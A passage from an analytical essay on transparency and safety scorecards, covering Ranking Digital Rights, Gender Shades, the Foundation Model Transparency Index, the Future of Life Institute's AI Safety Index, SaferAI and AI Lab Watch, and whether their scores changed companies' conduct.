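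Researchers at Ranking Digital Rights score only what a company has made public, so a company with good practices and poor documentation will get a low score. Before publication, the researchers send each company its preliminary results, and the company can comment or point to documents they missed. The index can therefore affect a company before outsiders see the score.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes an outside evaluation of the 2018 edition of RDR's index, which found the index clearly influential. The researcher, Lauren Kogen, read RDR's internal documents and interviewed people at 14 civil society groups and 11 companies. Interviews can show that company staff know about an index and use it, but they are weaker evidence of how much a company changed. Staff who agree to talk to an evaluator may also take the index more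 seriously than those who don't.

Campaigners can use an index to make specific demands. In May 2021 the digital rights group Access Now wrote to the leaders of 26 companies, asking each for at least one achievable improvement based on its results in the 2020 index (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Access Now and Ranking Digital Rights ask 26 ICT companies*, 2021). Kogen's *From Statistics to Stories* (2024) examines whether indices can help social movements communicate, using the 2018 evaluation. According to a post about this kind of research on the Ranking Digital Rights site, journalists often distrust activists but regard index data as more objective, though activists find the data very hard to use.

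The most recent edition, from June 2026, covers 12 telecom companies. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026) reports that the average score rose from 29 out of 100 in 2022 to 34, and that nine of the 12 companies improved. Much of the improvement was in governance, such as boards taking formal responsibility for human rights. For the first time, every company said it carried out some kind of human rights or risk assessment, though the detail varied widely. Four also explained for the first time how customers could opt out of targeted advertising.

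RDR suggests that these changes may partly reflect a 2023 European Union directive on sustainability reporting, which emphasises board oversight, risk management and data governance, the areas where companies improved most. The directive also influenced multinationals based outside Europe, so the companies might have published much of this information without the index.

Companies disclosed much less about what they did in practice. None published figures on the content or accounts they had restricted under their own rules. Only AT&T, MTN and Telefónica published any data on government orders to block web addresses or user accounts. All 12 acknowledged that governments might order them to shut down a network, but only three promised to resist orders they considered inappropriate.

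MTN's score rose while outsiders lost a way to check its conduct. The company climbed from sixth place in RDR's ranking in 2022 to second in 2026 after substantially improving its policies. Meanwhile, it left the Global Network Initiative, which independently assesses how its members handle government pressure. MTN may be treating its customers as well as before, or better, but RDR's score can't replace that assessment.

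The recent history of Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) shows that an index may struggle to apply steady pressure. RDR moved from New America, an American think tank, to the World Benchmarking Alliance in January 2024. By the time it published its 2026 edition it was independent again, with a nonprofit sponsor handling its finances, according to RDR's *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026). Its 2025 edition on the largest internet companies found that they had stagnated and in some cases become less transparent. That edition was the first in three years, and companies have less reason to prepare for the next one if they don't know when it will appear.

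The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, used a much simpler scorecard. It first published *Who Has Your Back* in 2011, awarding stars to companies that, for example, demanded a warrant before giving the government users' messages, or published reports on government requests for data. By 2015 enough companies did these things that the group combined several of the original stars into one for accepted industry practice. Companies could see what they had to do to earn a star more easily than they could with 300 items. But Edward Snowden had revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, and companies wanted to reassure their customers. They may have changed their practices for that reason and used the scorecard only as a guide.

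### The companies that Gender Shades named

The strongest evidence that public naming can change practice comes from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. The test images were portraits of members of parliament, with a much more even mix of skin types than most test sets had. All three programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The audit named their makers as Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++.

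For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about 15 months after the original measurements and six months after those results were published. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. For each program, the table shows the gap in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates. Darker-skinned women always had the highest error rate.

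| Company | In the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

The three companies from the first audit had all released new versions. Their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, while those on lighter-skinned men, already very low, hardly changed. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, but neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

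Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they could have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. This is implausible for Amazon. If its error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen by even 17.7 points, the smallest improvement among the named companies, it would have started at about 49%, hardly better than guessing at random. Kairos would have started at about 40%, which is more plausible, since IBM and Megvii had started at around 35%.

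The comparison covers only five companies, and nobody assigned them at random. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit. The named companies may have had more engineers available or been planning an update anyway. But IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, so the audit very probably influenced at least the timing or content of the updates.

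The companies could also have tuned their programs to the test. They did not receive the test photographs between the two audits, so simple memorisation is unlikely, but the first paper contained enough information to rebuild the set. IBM tested its new program on its own version of the set and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. IBM had counted only results in which the program was at least 99% confident, so its figure was much lower than the error rate a customer who used every answer would see.

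Better results on this test did not make face analysis fair in general. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM also tried to make its data more diverse by collecting photographs from Flickr, whose users had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. The audit measured accuracy, so a company could improve its result in ways that reduced people's privacy.

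Raji and Buolamwini also recorded policy changes. In 2018 Microsoft set up a committee on AI ethics and IBM published principles on trust and transparency. It is harder to credit the audit for these changes than for the new software, because many technology companies were doing similar things. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, while Amazon and Microsoft put limits on selling the technology to police. Those decisions came during mass protests against racism in the United States, which were probably a much stronger influence than a two-year-old audit.

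### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many uses. In October 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities began rating the companies that make these models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) aimed partly to encourage developers to share more information. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company built its main model, how the model works and how people use it. One indicator was whether the company disclosed the wages of the workers who prepared its data.

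For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information on ten companies. The average score was 37, and Meta came first with 54. Six months later they used the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports. Fourteen of the 19 companies they contacted agreed, and the average rose to 58.

Most of the increase came from the reports. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without this new information, the average would have been about 44. The other seven points of the increase could have come from earlier disclosures, changes in which companies and models were rated, or public information that the researchers had missed in 2023.

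Some of the new disclosures were useful. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published its first standard documentation for its Jurassic-2 model, and its score rose from 25 to 75. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed that training its model had produced 207 tonnes of carbon emissions. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, which implied that it couldn't detect text from GPT-4. OpenAI's score rose by one point, although it had not changed its products.

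Another way to test the index's effect is to compare the eight companies rated in the first edition with the six new ones, much as Raji and Buolamwini compared named and unnamed companies. The six newcomers averaged 57.5, only about a point less than the others. The invitation to write a report therefore seems to have mattered more than getting a poor grade. The comparison slightly favours the newcomers, because three of the six let people download their models, compared with three of the other eight, and such companies tend to score higher. The newcomers could also have read the first edition and started preparing.

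A higher score did not always mean that a company had changed anything. The average score for disclosures about data workers rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies said they employed no outside data workers. Among the other 11 companies, the average was 36%. Companies also earned most of their credit for the easier disclosures. Twelve of the 14 described their models' risks, but only five got the point for evaluating unintended harms and four for evaluating deliberate misuse.

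There is some evidence of change inside the companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) says that companies developed internal processes in 2024 for preparing their reports. Several had said that getting lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to approve a disclosure was a major obstacle, so having a process should make the next disclosure easier. But the process concerns what a company tells outsiders, and need not affect how it builds or tests its models.

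### Why the average fell in 2025

In the 2025 edition the average fell 17 points to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall in the average is a poor measure of how much companies changed, because the researchers had changed the indicators, the selection of companies and the way they gathered evidence. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) nevertheless presented the results as an industry-wide decline in transparency.

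Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same from 2024 to 2025. Another 36 were versions of old ones, and 55 were new. Some standards became stricter. In 2024 a company could get a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Others became easier to meet. A company that lacked information, such as its energy use, could now get the point by saying so and naming the supplier that had it.

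The set of rated companies changed too. Five developers were no longer included, among them BigCode, a project with Hugging Face and ServiceNow that had led the 2024 list with 85 points. Four companies joined, averaging only 21.5 points. The third change was in the evidence. Seven companies wrote their own reports, but the researchers had to search for information on the other six, with help from an AI agent. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

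Some of these changes can be separated using the published scores. The averages in the last two rows of the table are calculated from individual companies' scores.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine companies in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own report both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

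About two-thirds of the fall disappears when the comparison includes only companies in both editions, and almost all of it disappears when the comparison is also limited to companies whose evidence came from company reports in both years. The last row may hide some of the fall, because it leaves out companies that stopped writing reports, and these may have become more secretive. The indicators also differ in every row. But the table gives little evidence that the typical company became much less open in a single year.

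Although the average was steady, some companies' scores rose or fell sharply. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14. Mistral, which did not write its own report in 2025, lost 37. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the most transparent in 2023 and the least transparent in 2025.

Some companies clearly disclosed less, regardless of which indicators were used. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the amount of training data, computing power and energy it had used, but in 2025 it published none of these. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 that described which kinds of content the model should avoid, but published none for Llama 4. Mistral's decline was partly because its main model in 2024 was free to download and the one in 2025 was not.

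The index still drew out new information. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made security commitments to the US government had published nothing about how they protected their models from theft. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index now described such measures, and say that the index led some of them to do so. Outsiders can compare these descriptions, but can't tell from them whether a thief would succeed.

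The next change in disclosure may be even harder to credit to the index. European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues designed some of the 2025 indicators to match the official template. They expect the law to raise future scores. If it does, companies will be disclosing more, but mostly because the law requires it.

### Whether large developers aim for the middle

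Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the most prominent AI developers, ranked near the middle of the 2025 index, between fourth and ninth place. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low position but have no incentive to be highly transparent.

The five companies probably did not cluster by chance. If they had been placed at random among the 13, the chance of all five falling within some run of six places would be about 3%. The earlier editions also provide some support. Amazon rose from 12 in 2023, the lowest score on record, to 41 the next year. Meta and OpenAI started near the top and let their scores fall, as one might expect if leading the index had brought them little benefit.

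The explanation does not apply to every large company, though. IBM came first, while xAI tied for last and apparently accepted the result. Microsoft, another member of the forum, declined to take part in 2025, which avoids a low rank more reliably than disclosing more would.

The five companies could also have reached the middle without aiming for it, by keeping quiet about how they build their models while publishing detailed policies on how people may use them. They have similar reasons for secrecy, since they face lawsuits over training data and fierce competition, and they have the staff to write the policies. On average, the five did considerably worse than other companies on disclosures about building models and slightly better on disclosures about their use.

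Companies' responses to their draft scores offer a better test of whether they mainly wanted to avoid the bottom. If they did, those with the lowest draft scores should have worked hardest to improve them. Companies gained 9.7 points on average after seeing their drafts, but AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points, even though its draft score was already well above average. Anthropic had not written a report but still discussed its results with the researchers at length. Some companies evidently care about their scores even when they are in no danger of coming last. Draft and final scores for every company would show whether the five forum members behaved differently.

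Customers may give companies a stronger reason to score well than the ranking does. Some developers told the researchers in 2024 that they had taken part because customers asked about transparency. In 2025 the top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sold mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy, so a score of 95 helps it sell them. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39, so having business customers evidently doesn't guarantee a high score.

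## How AI safety scorecards arrive at a grade

Anyone can recompute a score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index by adding up its yes-or-no points. The best-known safety scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), relies much more on judgement. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts read the evidence on nine companies and gave them letter grades. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral, and three Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

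The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment has six indicators on how a company tests its current models for dangerous abilities. Current Harms has nine, including benchmark results, privacy, safety incidents and military use. Safety Frameworks has four on the company's framework for severe risks, and Existential Safety has four on its preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and Accountability has four, three of them about whistleblowing. Information Sharing has ten on what a company discloses and which public positions it takes.

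### From evidence to a letter

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a survey of about 35 questions, mostly multiple choice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. The staff then compiled all of this into grading sheets showing each company's record on every indicator.

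The reviewers, who were volunteers according to the Future of Life Institute, graded only the domains that matched their expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain. They did not have to score the indicators separately and could weight each one as they liked.

The sheets describe what each letter means, so in principle every company could get an A. In Existential Safety, an A means the company has a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards, a C means it has a basic strategy with few technical safeguards, and an F means it has no credible strategy. The institute converts letters to numbers on the American university scale, where an A is 4, a B is 3, a C is 2, a D is 1 and an F is 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

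Anthropic came first. The table shows some of the evidence in each domain and the grade it received.

| Domain | In its favour | Against it | Grade | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Strong tests for hidden goals and automated AI research | No independent audit | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | Good benchmark results | Military work | B− | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | Detailed thresholds and risk tiers | Weakened promise to pause | B− | 2.7 |
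| Existential Safety | 46 safety papers since 2023 | No explicit strategy for controlling advanced AI | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and Accountability | Public whistleblowing policy | Weak standards for investigating reports | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | Publishes its chatbot's standing instructions and intended behaviour | Weaker commitments despite sharper warnings | B+ | 3.3 |

The six values average 2.55, but the published score is 2.66, probably because the institute rounds letters down. Anthropic's overall grade was a C+, even though 2.66 is much closer to a B−. If the domain letters work the same way, Anthropic's C+ in Risk Assessment could stand for any average from 2.3 up to 2.7. The overall score could then be anything from 2.55 to 2.90, which includes 2.66. Each of the nine published scores is higher than the average of that company's letters, which also suggests rounding down.

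Outsiders can't check more than this, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and publishes the domain results only as letters. The decimal scores behind those letters can change the ranking. Alibaba Cloud's letter grade was at least as good as Z.ai's in every domain and better in Governance, but Z.ai ranked one place higher, with a score of 0.88 to Alibaba Cloud's 0.87.

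A small difference in score can also change the letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the results table but a C+ in the accompanying text, and only the C would be a drop from the previous edition. The score is 0.02 short of a C+. If four reviewers graded a domain and one had given OpenAI a B− instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by 0.03, enough for a C+.

Averages also hide disagreement. A company with four Cs and a company with two As and two Fs both average 2.0, but reviewers disagree much more about the second. The reviewers did differ over missing evidence. In Governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that no cases of retaliation had been reported there.

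Reviewers choose the weights within each domain, but the institute weights the domains equally. If a reviewer weights a domain's indicators equally, each of the four Governance indicators counts for about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten Information Sharing indicators for about 1.7%. Because the domains count equally, Anthropic's B+ in Information Sharing can make up for its D+ in Existential Safety. If Existential Safety counted for half of the overall score, Anthropic's grades would average 2.05, a C.

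The order of the top four depends much less on these weights. Anthropic's letter grade was at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's was at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's was always better than Meta's. OpenAI led in Risk Assessment, but not by enough to earn a better letter than Anthropic. This makes the index more robust at the top than the U.S. News law school ranking.

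### What would raise a grade

A company that wants a better grade can change what it does, publish a document, score higher on a benchmark or take a public position. The table sorts the 37 indicators by the most direct way to improve each one. The counts are approximate because several indicators fit more than one row.

| Most direct way to improve | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Change a practice | About 15 | Outside testing before release, watermarks on AI output, support for outside researchers |
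| Publish a document | About 13 | Safety framework, whistleblowing policy, description of a model's intended behaviour |
| Take a public position | About 5 | Signing a code of practice, supporting safety laws |
| Score higher on a benchmark | 4 | Two Stanford benchmarks, TrustLLM, tests from the Center for AI Safety |

Some of the practices would be hard to fake. One is a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures whether access to a model makes people better at a dangerous task, such as work towards a biological weapon. The reviewers found that no company had run one on the flagship model under review. A company would have to recruit participants and might get an embarrassing result, so running a trial at all would be a meaningful change.

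Even for practices, reviewers mostly see a company's own description. They also have to judge whether the practice addresses the risk. OpenAI got credit for strong external testing, but told the institute that some of this testing finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. That was too late to guard against the model misbehaving during that internal use.

Documents matter most in the Safety Frameworks domain, where a company can improve its standing on all four indicators by rewriting one policy. The four companies without their own framework received a little credit for signing general safety commitments. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai, had signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which include a promise to publish a framework. Their signatures also count under a separate indicator in Information Sharing, so a company can get some credit in two domains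 for promising a framework it hasn't yet published.

A company can have a good written policy and still lose marks for its conduct. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. They could do this because one of the indicators covers how a company actually treats people who speak up, and the grading sheets included news reports. This guards against the decoupling of policy from practice, but only when somebody talks to a journalist.

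The benchmark results come from outside testers, so a company can't improve them by rewording a policy. Its scores can still rise if it tunes its models to the tests or if the models become more capable in general. The reviewers thought passing these tests showed little more than basic functionality.

A company's grade can also depend on the law where it operates. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation because Chinese developers answer more to the government than to published voluntary promises. The summary makes the comparison fairer, but it also gives companies credit for rules they did not choose. The institute says the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect their regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership.

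### Credit for the institute's own survey and statement

One indicator in Information Sharing records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Answering is worth rewarding because the institute publishes the answers in full, and outsiders can't otherwise learn much about internal monitoring or the financial ties between a company and its testers. Meta, for example, used the survey to describe a whistleblowing policy that it does not publish.

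Answering a rater's survey already helps a company by supplying evidence for other indicators, so a separate indicator for answering rewards it twice. A company that publishes the same facts on its own website misses the second reward. The rater also has an interest in getting answers, since an index that companies ignore looks less important. By contrast, U.S. News still ranked the law schools that boycotted it and did not lower their scores for refusing its survey.

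Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The grading sheet describes the statement as an open letter backed by a broad coalition, but doesn't name the organiser. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute organised it.

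The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (2026), lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, among the signatories. Having signed the statement, Russell presumably thinks that companies should sign it too. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and absence of conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests that Russell stood to gain financially.

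Supporters of such an indicator can argue that a company's position on superintelligence is part of its conduct, because the company is trying to build it. A chief executive who publicly accepts a condition on building it gives employees and governments something to cite later. Russell described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Political positions can also have practical effects, since lobbying against a safety law may do more harm than having a badly written policy.

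One objection to this indicator is that it measures agreement with the rater. A careful developer might decline to sign because it believes a ban would be unenforceable or would give less careful competitors the lead. The statement is also not binding, so a careless developer could sign it without changing its practices. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only company leader to sign, and Z.ai still got an F in Existential Safety. In this edition, the signature was a poor guide to the reviewers' opinion of a company's preparations.

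Neither indicator seems to have counted for much. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, yet it got a D in Information Sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud, which did neither. A single indicator could still change the grade of a company near a boundary. xAI, which did not answer the survey this time, scored 0.65 overall and needed 0.70 to avoid an F. If reviewers had weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, going from an F to an A on the survey alone would have raised xAI's overall score to about 0.72.

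The institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, which raises a broader question about its role in the grading. In the press release for the summer index, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The independent panel protects the grades from direct interference, but the institute chooses the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence the reviewers read, all of which can influence the grades.

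### Who gets graded, and what graders can't see

A company must first qualify for the index, partly on the popularity of its models. The institute used Arena's leaderboard on 11 April 2026 to identify the developers with the most capable models, then considered whether they were still investing in new ones. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model near the top of the leaderboard, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was continuing its research towards superintelligence.

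Concentrating on leading developers makes sense because their models probably pose the greatest risks. But it means a leaderboard based largely on which answers people like helps determine which companies face questions about safety. Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA have all published safety frameworks, but none of the three companies appears in the index.

The institute acknowledges several other limitations. Companies control most of the evidence, so a low grade may mean a company is careless or just secretive. The institute has to assume that official reports are truthful because it can't verify what companies say. It leaves out spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it, and its methods may undervalue a good safety culture, which is hard to document. Benchmarks and reported incidents also miss much of the harm that AI may do, such as effects on education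 or mental health.

The lowest grades are the least informative because they can reflect missing evidence. Anthropic's C+ in Risk Assessment reflects hundreds of pages of documentation that reviewers could criticise, while DeepSeek's F in the same domain reflects almost no evidence. DeepSeek may have tested its models for dangerous abilities without disclosing it, or it may not have tested them. The institute treats both as failures, which is reasonable if the aim is to encourage disclosure, but the F doesn't measure how dangerous the company's models are.

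### SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, takes a narrower approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept, as a number or a description.

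Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully a company's framework addresses it. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four groups that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these groups, in that order, for an overall average of 34%. OpenAI scored 33% overall, the median company scored 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

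Two SaferAI researchers made the initial judgements and two others checked them. Stelling and colleagues published a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion. A company that disagrees with a score can therefore find the sentence that led to it, which it cannot do with a domain grade in the AI Safety Index.

The drawback of this precision is that SaferAI now assesses only what companies promise in their frameworks. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents, but these were hard to compare consistently. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual documentation. A rating based only on the framework can't take this into account. The criteria also don't measure how good a promise is, so a company can score well for defining a danger threshold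 that is far too high.

California can now fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. Vague frameworks are harder to violate, so companies have a legal reason to avoid the firm promises that SaferAI rewards. A low score may therefore partly reflect legal caution.

SaferAI also contributed to the framework of one of the companies it rated, G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 then came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose the contribution. The advice may have improved how G42 manages risk, or it may only have helped G42 learn what the criteria reward, and it's impossible to tell which from the score.

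The third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, is largely the work of one person. On its front page, Stein-Perlman (2025) expresses concern that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe and says the site collects actions companies can take and public information on what they are doing. Readers can click on any score for details. In the planning category, Google DeepMind got 26%, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek 0%.

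When Stein-Perlman released the current version of the scorecard in May 2025, the announcement said of its percentages, "I don't feel great about the numbers" (Stein-Perlman, 2025, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*). A reader asked why the site then had so many of them, and Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed real information and were much better than nothing. Another asked what a score of 37% would mean. That is a fair question for all three scorecards, but SaferAI answers it best because it states what each step on its scale requires.

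| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores | Seven outside experts | SaferAI researchers | Mainly one person |
| Evidence | Public material and a survey | Published frameworks only | Public information |
| What readers can check | The evidence, but not individual grades | Quotations and reasons for every score | Details behind each score |
| Main purpose | To put pressure on companies' reputations | To set a standard and show companies how to meet it | To collect information |

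The purposes overlap more than the table suggests. Chow (2024) reported that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, wanted the ratings to develop a clear standard for handling risk, but SaferAI also expects public comparison to affect reputations. Stein-Perlman originally hoped for public attention too, but wrote in a discussion of *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that this had seemed unlikely even before the launch. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of these, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, do take only modest effort, but others, such as restoring a promise to pause development, could make a company lose its lead.

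### Why agreement between scorecards proves less than it seems to

All three scorecards put Google DeepMind well ahead of xAI or close to it, and both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. But the scorecards share some material, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than three separate investigations would provide. The index takes its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence behind its own assessment, though the institute's reviewers did their own grading. For Existential Safety, the institute started from AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research, then added newer papers and more companies.

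Five of the companies with a framework in the index also appear in SaferAI's 2025 assessment. Both rank Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and xAI at the bottom. They differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, which SaferAI scored one percentage point apart. This is some evidence that different people reach similar judgements when they read similar material under the same headings. It is much weaker evidence that these are the right headings, or that a company with a better framework is safer.

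Google DeepMind scored 20% overall on AI Lab Watch and Meta only 5%, but Meta was slightly ahead at SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues explain Meta's lead there by noting that its framework described possible disasters in more detail and made firmer promises about monitoring, while Google DeepMind's left more to the company's discretion. AI Lab Watch also counted things outside the framework, such as published research. A reader who saw only one of these scorecards might misjudge which company was more careful.

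If a developer's documents exaggerated how carefully it tests its models, and no employee or journalist contradicted them, all three scorecards could give the developer too much credit, and adding more raters of the same kind would not help.

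## Whether scorecards have changed AI developers' conduct

Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition of the AI Safety Index, gave Anthropic a C and Meta an F. Three more editions had followed by July 2026, and six companies have been in all four. If the index makes developers more careful, these companies' scores (where an A is 4) should have risen.

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
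|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average of the six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Number of reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

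The six companies' average score rose by 0.38 points in 19 months, a little more than a third of a letter grade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gained an average of 0.65 points, and the other three gained an average of 0.11.

Most of the rise came between the first two editions, when the institute also changed the index most. It cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and replaced a domain called Transparency and Communication with one called Information Sharing. Anthropic went from a D+ in the old domain to an A− in the new one, OpenAI from a D− to a B, and Google DeepMind from a D to a B. Judging by the letter grades, this domain accounts for about three-quarters of the three companies' combined gain. Some of what reviewers now gave credit for was not new. Anthropic had published its chatbot's standing instructions since August 2024, and OpenAI had first published a description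 of its models' intended behaviour in May 2024.

The panel also changed, and only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell graded companies for all four editions. Comparing only their grades would be fairer, but those grades are confidential.

The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because the institute kept all 35 indicators and added only two, on safety incidents and military use. From one edition to the next, the top three companies' results barely changed, Meta's improved, and Z.ai's and xAI's got worse. The new indicators don't explain the two declines, because both indicators are in the Current Harms domain, where xAI already had an F and Z.ai's grade rose.

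Existential Safety, the domain closest to the institute's main concern, has hardly changed. No company has scored above a D+ there in any edition.

### Scored items that changed

Overall scores combine many things, so it helps to look at particular items. Whistleblowing policies are a good test because the Future of Life Institute told companies exactly what to do. Its *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded in July 2025 that only OpenAI had published its full policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published fragments, and xAI had described its policy only in the institute's survey. The institute advised all four to match OpenAI. By December, Anthropic had promised to publish its policy, and Google DeepMind had described its own in the survey. By July 2026, Anthropic had published its policy, but the other three still had no full public policy.

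One in four is a modest result for something the institute said would take relatively little effort. OpenAI's policy can't count as a success for the index, because the company published it in October 2024, before the first edition and after journalists revealed that OpenAI had been imposing very restrictive agreements not to criticise the company.

Anthropic also got no clear reward for publishing its full policy. Its grade for Governance and Accountability fell from an A− in July 2025, before it had done so, to a B a year later, when the policy was public. But the institute had moved lobbying to another domain between the two grades, so they don't measure quite the same thing.

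The policies are still incomplete. The institute rated them from 0 to 10 on 29 features, and the averages were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google DeepMind and 5.4 for OpenAI. No company earned any points for measuring how well its system worked, for example by tracking how long investigations took or whether staff suffered retaliation.

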